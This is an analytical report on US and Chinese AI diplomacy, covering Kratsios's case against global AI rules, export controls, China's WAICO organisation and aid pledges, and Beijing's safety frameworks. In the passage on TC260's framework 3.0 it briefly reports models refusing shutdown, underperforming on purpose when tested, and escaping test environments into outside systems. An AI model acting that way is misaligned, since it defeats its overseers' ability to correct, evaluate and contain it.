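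The administration's alternative also has a sovereignty problem. Kratsios told governments that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, and that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country. In practice, he was recommending American technology. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) says that countries worried about their independence may prefer open Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which they can run and modify themselves. Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at CNAS, saw a tension between publicly calling for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American systems when foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud providers.

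Kratsios responded to this worry in Delhi by saying that American companies could build data centres abroad that belonged to the host country, and that American open-source models could be trained further on local data and in local languages. That would address part of the worry, but the host would still need new chips from the United States, and an American licence to get them whenever the US government chose to require one.

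### Bureaucracy and adoption

Kratsios's second argument is that international bureaucracy would slow the spread of useful AI. He called adoption the critical bottleneck and said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a warning, describing it as a foundation for abundance that the world had abandoned out of fear.

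Advocates of an AI treaty also use the nuclear power industry as a model, and the comparison supports them at least as well as it supports Kratsios. International inspection did not stop countries from building reactors. Slovakia gets around 60 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, and as a non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Accidents, construction costs and national licensing did much more to hold the industry back. The effect of national licensing partly supports Kratsios, though, since a treaty on AI would work through national regulators, and they could be slow.

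Most proposals for a frontier treaty concern the training and release of a few very capable models. A hospital in Kenya would not normally need anyone's permission to use an existing model. A delay to the next model would hurt people who might have benefited from it sooner, and the harm could be large if that model would have sped up medical research. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and the administration and its critics disagree about that.

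Kratsios also accepted more regulation than his slogan suggests. He named lack of trust as one of two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and said that regulatory and other policy frameworks were "necessary to earn the public's trust". He had in mind national rules for particular uses and industries. A treaty on frontier models would instead regulate systems by capability, before anyone has chosen a use for them, so it would conflict with his approach even if every government wrote its own rules.

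### Chinese influence over international bodies

The worry about Chinese influence has some basis, since Chinese companies have been active in writing technical standards at the International Telecommunication Union, including for facial recognition. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, though otherwise critical of the plan, calls the aim of countering China in such bodies "good and welcome" but questions whether the United States has the capacity to do it. The State Department had dismissed more than 1,300 employees less than two weeks before the plan appeared.

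The obvious objection is that a country loses influence over a body by staying out of it. By participating, the Biden administration was able to draft the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI and bring in China as a co-sponsor. The resolution that created the scientific panel also guards against capture by allowing no more than two members of any one nationality, and the panel has two Americans and two Chinese. By voting against the panel, the United States gave up some of its say in how the panel works without reducing China's. The January 2026 order to leave 66 international bodies and agreements departed further from the Action Plan's advice to compete from inside.

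The administration could argue that taking part lends authority to bodies where most members disagree with it, and that the 117 to 2 vote shows how little it could expect to win. That is a fair argument for avoiding the UN, but it does not apply to an agreement negotiated directly with China or among the handful of countries with frontier developers, because the United States could block anything it disliked in those talks.

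### Competition with China

The fourth reason is that if the United States is ahead in a race, a limit on frontier development gives away its advantage. This objection would apply in any forum. Libertad Digital reported in September 2026 that Trump had rejected regulation to keep the country's lead over China. The AI Action Plan makes the same case about American rules and calls for removing them so that companies can move faster.

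This argument is strong against unilateral limits but much weaker against a treaty that binds China equally, since each side would give up some speed in return for the other doing so. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a bargain in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences and long-range missile launchers because each preferred a capped competition to an open one. Racing also makes it harder for either side to pause for safety work that both might want.

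Under equal limits, however, the leader gives up more than a follower, particularly if the follower can use the pause to catch up or to cheat unnoticed. The later section on verification covers whether cheating could be detected. The leader also has a reason to negotiate early, since it can ask for better terms while it is still ahead. American officials have not said publicly what terms would be good enough, so it is impossible to know whether competition gives the United States a reason to bargain hard or to refuse to bargain at all.

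### What a blanket refusal leaves out

The United States endorsed the Delhi summit's closing declaration on 21 February 2026, a day after Kratsios's speech. More than eighty countries endorsed it, including China. The declaration called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI and for sharing the technology's benefits widely. It presented its projects as voluntary and contained no binding duties or limits on developers' work.

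The endorsement still shows that the administration had no fixed rule against multilateral texts on AI, even broad and largely symbolic ones of the kind Kratsios had just warned against. Delhi's emphasis on access and adoption suited American policy better than the Paris statement had. The administration has also promoted its own declarations. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration with allies on securing supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs, which India joined during the Delhi summit.

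The day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, Trump made a proposal that is harder to reconcile with a rejection of international control. He told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

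The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It binds both the United States and China but has no inspection body. Governments negotiated for years over a system of declarations and visits until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Bush administration argued that the system would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and companies.

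Trump's proposal reopened a question that an earlier Republican president had closed. An AI system might, for example, search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. But Trump did not say in the speech what the system would examine, who would run it, or whether a suspected state would have to let anyone in. The proposal would also put no duty on AI developers, because inspectors would be using AI to look for biological weapons. It does show that Trump was willing, at least in a speech, to have an international system check whether states, including the United States, were keeping a binding ban, so his objection to global governance of AI can't rest on a general hostility to verification.

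### Licences and exports in place of agreement

Washington has meanwhile used other means to influence how AI develops abroad. The most forceful is export control, the licensing of sales of chips and other technology to foreigners. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American designs or equipment, so American licensing rules can affect data centres in Asian countries that never agreed to them.

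The Biden administration relied heavily on export controls. Its last, the diffusion framework of January 2025, would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, and Kratsios told an audience in Delhi that the framework had put partners such as India in a "second tier". Janet Egan of CNAS described the new approach as a move from restriction towards promoting American technology overseas. Restrictions on China remained, and the Action Plan proposed tightening them with location checks built into advanced chips, closer monitoring of sales and new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

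In November 2026, days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a gap in these controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. According to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard, the rule would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain an American licence for advanced chips, to stop China and other adversaries from using American-designed processors offshore. The rule came amid an alleged espionage scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, which had emboldened members of Congress who want tougher controls.

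Export controls, unlike the declarations, are legally binding. The Commerce Department enforces them, and a company that breaks them can face fines, prosecution or the loss of its supplies. But they are American law, and they give the United States no duty to any other country. They slow some foreign developers without limiting what American companies train at home. The US government can also loosen them when it likes. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A treaty between the two countries would give China a legal claim to the agreed terms.

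The other instrument is the American AI Exports Program, which an executive order created on the day the Action Plan was published. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) explains that the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages and markets the ones it selects abroad. A package can include chips, servers, data storage, cloud services, models and applications, so a foreign customer gets a working system from one source.

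The administration expanded the offer in Delhi. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists four additions:

- a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages;
- a branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, that would help to install AI in public services;
- a World Bank fund and other new sources of finance;
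- work by CAISI and its parent institute on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

By November 2026 the programme had reached South-East Asia. The Taiwanese journalist 楊 (2026), relaying an Epoch Times report in *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」*, mentions cooperation with the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei, including a 37-million-dollar contract between an American company and the Philippine defence department. Malaysia was thus a customer of the exports programme and a target of the new licence rule in the same month.

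CSIS notes that the executive order aims to spread American technologies, standards and governance models worldwide, although Kratsios told an audience in Delhi that the United States did not want to impose global standards. A country that buys the whole export package will probably adopt many American technical and security standards. It gets no say in the models that American companies train next, and no promise that Washington will keep supplying it.

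## What does China offer other countries on AI?

China offers developing countries training, technology and a larger say in the rules for AI. It made the first such offer in October 2023, and in July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to carry on the work. The offers do not require recipients to renounce any kind of AI, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear states to forgo nuclear weapons. But China has few obligations to the recipients, because most of its promises are in declarations and speeches and it decides how much to deliver.

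### The 2023 initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and lending abroad. The day before, the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Xi's officials must have drafted the initiative earlier, but it is aimed at the same policy of restricting chip sales. It opposes technological monopolies, unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, and exclusive groups that hold other countries back.

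The initiative declares that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It calls for open-source release of AI technology and for help to developing countries, but it does not say who should give this help, how much or by when, so no country could claim anything under it. China also supported talks at the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI, but the organisation China launched less than three years later is outside the UN system.

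### A UN resolution and ten workshops

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping other countries develop and use AI by supporting training, computing, data and infrastructure. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The United States supported it, three months after China co-sponsored the American resolution on safe AI.

The resolution covers only civilian AI. It encourages governments to help developing countries and to keep the business environment for AI fair and non-discriminatory. Chinese diplomats can cite that last phrase against American chip controls, but it has no legal force. Each government chooses whether to help. Although China wrote the text, it took on no greater duty than any other country.

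China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a more specific plan at the UN that September. The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All covers infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety. In it, China promised to hold ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. It held a workshop in Shanghai in September 2024 and another in Beijing the following May. Most public information about these events comes from Chinese officials and state media, so it is hard to judge what the participants learned or whether they used it.

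In December 2024 China and Zambia set up a group of countries at the UN to promote AI capacity-building. The group gave China a standing forum for the subject in New York, but it did not oblige members to pay for anything.

### The 2025 Action Plan

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual trade show and policy meeting in Shanghai, issued the next text, a 13-point plan, on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. In Xinhua's translation, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the plan states that AI can be "an international public good", meaning something that should benefit all countries.

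The 2025 plan is addressed to every government and covers data, energy use, technical standards and safety as well as aid. On capacity-building, it recommends joint laboratories, training, shared datasets, and help with data centres and networks for poorer countries. It also recommends matching countries that need AI products with suppliers. It gives no amounts for any of this. Other governments did not sign the plan, and China can decide how much of it to carry out.

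### How China founded WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same conference. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents the proposal as part of an effort to make AI development and governance more open, inclusive and equitable. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. By June 2026, officials in Beijing were inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

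Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Wang signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way.

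TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relays a Reuters report, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The Asian founders include Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. No member of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, was a founder.

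More countries signed within weeks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds that Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day and Dominica the day before. These eight would bring the total to 37. In November, the Foreign Ministry put the total at 38 and called all of them founding members.

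The members are not simply a bloc opposed to the West. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that deal with both the United States and China. Georgia had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, on the same day as the United States, and evidently saw no conflict between the two agreements.

On 6 November 2026, China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in a one-sentence decision, which 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) prints in full. The State Council can approve less important agreements alone, so Beijing seems to have regarded this one as important. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) quote Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that China was the first country to ratify it.

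Russia followed on 18 November. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the Russian foreign ministry to notify China's government, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026). That instruction suggests China keeps the official record of who has joined.

WAICO was not yet operating in July, although many news reports that month described it as already established. 第一财经's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), which relays China's state broadcaster, said the agreement laid the foundation for the organisation's formal establishment and that China would work with the other founders to start operations soon. In November Guo was still talking about getting it into operation.

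### What members owe

The agreement is a treaty, so WAICO is the first of these Chinese offers that could create binding duties. Those duties are difficult to identify because the Foreign Ministry's account of the signing and the state broadcaster's report only summarise the agreement, and the published decision to ratify doesn't include the text.

According to the broadcaster's report, the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership. The report does not explain how members vote, who pays, how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect, or how a member can leave. These details would show how far China has agreed to be bound.

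The voting rules matter most. The report says that WAICO's members will respect one another's sovereign equality, which could mean one vote each. If so, the others could outvote China. But international organisations often give some members more votes than others. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, China has about a quarter of the votes and major decisions need three-quarters, so it can block them alone. Funding could give China similar influence in WAICO without a formal veto, because WAICO would find it hard to defy China if it depended on China's money.

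WAICO's agreement may well need few ratifications to take effect. The convention of the International Organization for Mediation, which China and more than thirty other countries founded in Hong Kong in 2025, needed only three and took effect within about three months of signing. If WAICO's agreement has no rule on withdrawal, the general law of treaties would apply. A member could then leave only if the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw, and it would have to give a year's notice.

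Mishustin's government in Russia accepted the WAICO agreement by decree. Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty on joining an international organisation if the organisation's decisions will bind Russia or if Russia transfers some of its powers to it. The government's lawyers therefore probably think neither condition applies to WAICO.

Chinese officials have said much the same to prospective members. The broadcaster's report describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that joining will not affect a country's dealings with others or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development. "Unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that members consider necessary, but the report does not mention any. Its three areas of work are:

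- capacity-building, which comes first, through training, technical cooperation, policy exchanges and joint research;
- matching supply with demand, industrial cooperation and shared open-source projects;
- support for the UN, including its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on technology that governments adopted in 2024.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, also lists safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives, so the organisation could take up safety rules later. For now, these accounts describe no inspectors, no penalties and no examination of members' most capable models.

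### Xi's 5,000 training places

Xi made his own promises when he opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July, the day after the signing. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, reports that China will also provide 30 countries with Mazu, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, and set up centres for applying AI with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Arab League and the South-East Asian group ASEAN.

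The 5,000 places come to 1,000 a year. The G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so each would get seven or eight places a year if China divided them equally. If China reserved them for WAICO's other members, each would get about 27. That could matter to a small ministry in Togo or Dominica that employs few AI specialists, but it would do little for Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people. China has made much larger training pledges in other fields, such as the 60,000 places it promised African countries in 2024 over the next three years.

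A place could also mean a week of lectures or a full degree, and the reports do not specify which.

Xi's pledges, as Caixin reports them, do not include any amount of computing power. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, told the conference that developing countries needed broader access to advanced models and computing. China can meet the need for models fairly cheaply because its companies already release capable ones for anyone to download. Providing computing power is harder because American export controls restrict China's own supply of the best chips.

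Governments rarely intend spoken aid pledges to be legally binding, and nothing in the reports of Xi's speech suggests he did. If China trained 3,000 people instead of 5,000, the countries that missed out could complain but would probably have no legal claim.

### The NPT's benefits without its restraints

China's programme resembles Article IV of the NPT, which promises help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the non-nuclear states got that promise in return for forgoing nuclear weapons and accepting inspections, and China asks for nothing comparable. A WAICO member can apparently train any model, keep it secret and use it for military purposes without losing its membership.

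Article IV is also a stronger promise, because it is a treaty duty on every party able to help. The difference is smaller in practice, because Article IV sets no quantities and the IAEA's main fund for technical help depends on voluntary contributions. A country that wants a particular reactor or laboratory has to negotiate for it, much as a country that wants a Chinese data centre does.

A promise not to build the technology would make more sense for nuclear weapons than for AI, because most recipients are not close to building a frontier model. Such a promise from Sudan, for example, would require no change from it and make nobody safer. China could attach more useful conditions, such as requiring recipients to keep powerful models away from criminals or to report serious accidents. Neither condition appears in the public descriptions of its offers.

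Countries that already get Chinese models free would have less reason to join a future treaty that offers AI technology in exchange for restraint. Suppliers can stop sending nuclear fuel to a country that breaks its promises, but they can't recall a model that a country has already downloaded. Chips, cloud services and future models would still be useful bargaining tools, because suppliers can withhold them.

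Accepting China's AI offers may have three other drawbacks, none of which limits how capable a recipient's AI can become. In its 2023 initiative, China invites recipients to join it in opposing technological monopolies and exclusive groups, which amounts to opposing American export controls. China also expects its diplomatic partners to recognise Beijing and not Taiwan, although that condition long predates its AI offers. Finally, a government that builds its public services on Chinese systems may find them expensive to replace.

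### Development aid

The case for seeing the programme as development aid starts with developing countries' need for a greater role in AI governance. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had taken part in none of seven prominent international efforts on AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, also complains that these countries are underrepresented and presents China's quick ratification as a response. The newspaper is not neutral about its own government, but its complaint about representation is correct.

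WAICO also gives its members a say from the start. The Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention mainly among its own members and other rich democracies, so a Tanzanian official had little chance to influence it.

The terms of membership also help China's case. The broadcaster reports that members can work with anyone else, so Indonesia can take Chinese training and still buy American chips. In its AI Action Plan, by contrast, Washington expects allies to copy American export controls. Guterres gave the programme some independent support. Caixin reports that he praised China's development of open-source models as valuable for the world and called open source essential for access to AI. He also asked for affordable computing and for common standards for testing models and deciding who is liable for harm, which free models alone would not provide.

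Freely available AI models are the most substantial thing that developing countries have received from China so far. A university in Pakistan can run a Chinese model on its own machines without China's permission or a paid licence. But private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek built the best-known models. They released them at least partly for commercial reasons and have no obligation to release new versions. The Chinese government can take credit for encouraging the releases, but it has not promised that they will continue.

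### Influence and markets

There is also good evidence that China wants influence. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been making inroads in South-East Asia through capacity-building, and that it "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in the AI race. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7's. Caixin describes WAICO as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead in global AI standards and infrastructure.

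The seat in Shanghai should help with that ambition. Chinese officials can easily attend meetings and meet the staff, and visiting ministers will see Chinese products. China will also gain if members come to support its positions in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote. Guo said WAICO would help build a "just and reasonable" system of global AI governance. China often uses that phrase when it argues that Western countries have too much power over international rules.

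China is open about its commercial interest in WAICO. The organisation's stated jobs include matching supply with demand, and China has much more AI to supply than nearly all the other members. Founders signed the agreement on the eve of a trade show, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's account, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), puts business deals and diplomacy together in its title. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended. According to Caixin, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, used the occasion to propose a WAICO regional office in his country and a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road.

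A ministry that adopts a free Chinese model may later pay a Chinese company for cloud computing, technical support or a system built around the model. Foreign engineers who train in Shanghai will probably know Chinese tools best when they go home. Russia, Iran and Cuba have a further reason to value ties with China, because American rules largely cut them off from advanced chips.

Most donors intend aid to serve their own interests as well as the recipient's. The American exports programme also mixes help for foreign governments with sales for American companies. A Cambodian hospital benefits from a useful system whatever Beijing's motives. The motives matter more for how reliable the help will be, since a government that gives aid to win support can withdraw it from countries that don't give that support.

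What WAICO does will be better evidence of China's aims than what China says about it. The view that China is offering aid will look stronger if WAICO funds a project that uses American technology, or lets members overrule China on its budget or standards. The view that China is seeking markets will look stronger if WAICO's training mainly prepares officials to buy from Huawei and Alibaba. The organisation has not yet delivered enough to judge between these views.

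## Would China accept limits on its own AI?

Chinese officials have said since 2023 that AI must stay under human control, and Chinese regulators already decide which chatbots companies may offer to the public. But Beijing has not publicly offered to limit the capabilities of Chinese models or to let foreign inspectors examine them. Most of its statements about controlling AI call on all countries to act, and the few that concern China alone describe domestic laws that Beijing can change.

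### Calls on all countries

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, given at the Shanghai conference in July, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked countries to align their rules and technical standards and to agree on a global framework "at an early date".

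The "we" in these passages means every country. When Xi spoke about China specifically, he said it was continuously improving its laws, policies and ethical principles to keep AI safe and controllable. Other governments can't hold China to that. The only promises in the speech that included numbers were the offers of aid.

Earlier statements follow the same pattern, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them. MIRI is an American research institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people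 ignore. He said China was ready to discuss robust rules under the UN.

Zhang's stop button is the most concrete of these ideas. A treaty could require each government to be able to shut down any model on its territory. But Zhang did not offer to let anyone test such a button in China, and he proposed no consequence for a country that lacked one.

China's 2023 governance initiative asked developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also called for testing based on risk level. These requests would cover Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, but the initiative sets no level of risk at which a developer would have to stop.

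Chinese officials have kept using this language as the debate has grown more heated. After American executives called for slower development in September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rejected "fearmongering", but the next day he called for moves to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI from "getting out of control". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that China was committed to a "bottom line of security", which Guo did not define. In Shenzhen that November, Xi asked the United States to coordinate with China on keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism for this coordination.

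### The safety governance frameworks

China's most detailed official thinking about extreme risks is in a series of technical documents. TC260, a standards committee guided by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published its first AI safety governance framework in 2024 and has revised it every September since. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

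The second version went further, warning of terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and of humans losing control of advanced systems (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Its proposals included keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and adding "circuit breakers" that could stop a system in an extreme situation.

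TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI development is already accelerating as models learn to improve themselves, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. An inset box describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately underperformed when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. Western safety researchers worry about the same behaviour.

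The framework's principles also include a promise to study "consensus guidelines" for catastrophic AI risks. Studying guidelines commits China to much less than obeying them would, but this is one of the few references in official Chinese documents to possible shared rules for the worst cases. The same paragraph makes innovation the first priority and risk prevention the starting point and the goal.

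The frameworks contain something like a risk threshold. TC260 grades AI systems by what they are used for, how intelligent they are and how widely they are used, and regulators are supposed to match their measures to the grade. The grading system does not itself limit what a developer may train, but countries could one day base a treaty threshold on grades like these if they agreed on how to test for them.

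*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) takes the English translation of the third version as a sign that Beijing wrote it for Western readers. This is weak evidence, because the first two versions also had official translations. Sheehan and Singer judged the second version to be mainly a roadmap for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They thought it was also meant to set an example abroad, without laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement. TC260 again released the third version during China's national cybersecurity week, a domestic event, so their judgement probably applies to it too.

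### China's conditions

Chinese officials attach four conditions to international rules on AI: the UN as the main channel, respect for sovereignty, an equal right to develop AI, and an end to American restrictions on chips.

Guo repeated in September the condition that the UN be the main channel. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's planning agency, said the same in June at the launch of a white paper on global governance. This condition seems to conflict with the Trump administration's rejection of UN governance of AI, but it does not rule out other channels. China founded WAICO outside the UN, and Fortune (2026) reports that China agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue after Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

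The two governments could also negotiate privately and take the result to the UN. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and the General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty in 1968.

Sovereignty is a condition about who writes the rules. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, which summarises an analysis by a Chinese research body, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, reports that China said in its submission at the UN that a few developed countries must not dictate global AI rules. A limit that China had helped to write and had ratified would meet that condition. Inspection is harder to reconcile with it, since foreigners would be examining Chinese laboratories that may also do military work.

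The demand for an equal right to develop AI would rule out a treaty that put China in the lower of two classes. China has not objected to two classes as such. It has held a privileged place in the NPT since it joined in 1992. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026), Lim writes that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said in June that China wanted a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). An equal cap on both powers could therefore be acceptable, though less so if American companies could keep using more capable models they had trained before the cap took effect.

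China's safety documents now include its complaint about chips. TC260's list of safety risks inherent to AI includes certain countries' use of technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. In July, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", his usual description of such controls. If a loss of chip supplies counts as a safety risk, Chinese negotiators can insist that safety talks address it.

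Beijing also suspects that the talks could become a new kind of restriction. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that Washington might use the talks to contain China's technological rise. China has not said publicly which limits it would accept if the United States lifted its controls, so the demand to lift them could be a firm precondition or an opening bid.

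### The nuclear precedent

China's record on nuclear arms is the strongest reason to doubt that it would accept limits on its AI while it is behind. China has long resisted formal nuclear discussions with the United States on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join talks the day after the United States agreed to come down to China's level, but that he did not expect this to happen.

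New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. China could have accepted that ceiling and still more than doubled its arsenal. Inspections and data exchanges would have been harder for it to accept, because a small nuclear force is safer if rivals do not know where all the missiles are.

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. One reason was American worry about China's nuclear build-up, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which describes the United States, Russia and China as three nuclear "peers". So China's absence can weaken a treaty even when China is not the strongest power, and its argument that it can stay out because its arsenal is smaller persuades fewer Americans as that arsenal grows.

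On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin declared that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces the full text, which contains no limit on anyone's weapons. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Still, China had broken off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, so agreeing to talk again is a small change. The 2024 break also suggests that Beijing might suspend AI talks over an unrelated dispute.

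### Does the nuclear reasoning apply to AI?

China's nuclear argument applies fairly well to an immediate freeze on AI. If both countries stopped training more capable models now, American companies would keep their lead. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". A ceiling somewhat above today's best models would be easier for China to accept, because its companies could keep catching up until they reached it.

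The argument is weaker in other respects. China has had the smaller nuclear arsenal for more than sixty years, but a claim to be behind in AI could quickly become outdated. Fortune reported in July that some technology analysts already saw China as an innovator, no longer just catching up.

China could also accept a small arsenal because a few hundred warheads that survive an attack are probably enough to deter one. Nobody has shown that having the second-best AI offers similar protection. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a short lead could become a very long one. China would then have more reason than the United States to want a limit, provided it could check that American companies were obeying it.

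China has also accepted inspection before. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times. The convention bans the weapons for every party, which meets China's demand for equal treatment. But China declared no stockpile of chemical weapons, so it gave up much less than it would by capping its best AI models.

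### The rules that bind Chinese developers

At home, China has some of the world's most demanding binding rules on AI companies. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

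Under TC260's 2024 requirements for the security assessment, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values". Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Chemical weapons and loss of control have so far appeared mostly in the non-binding frameworks.

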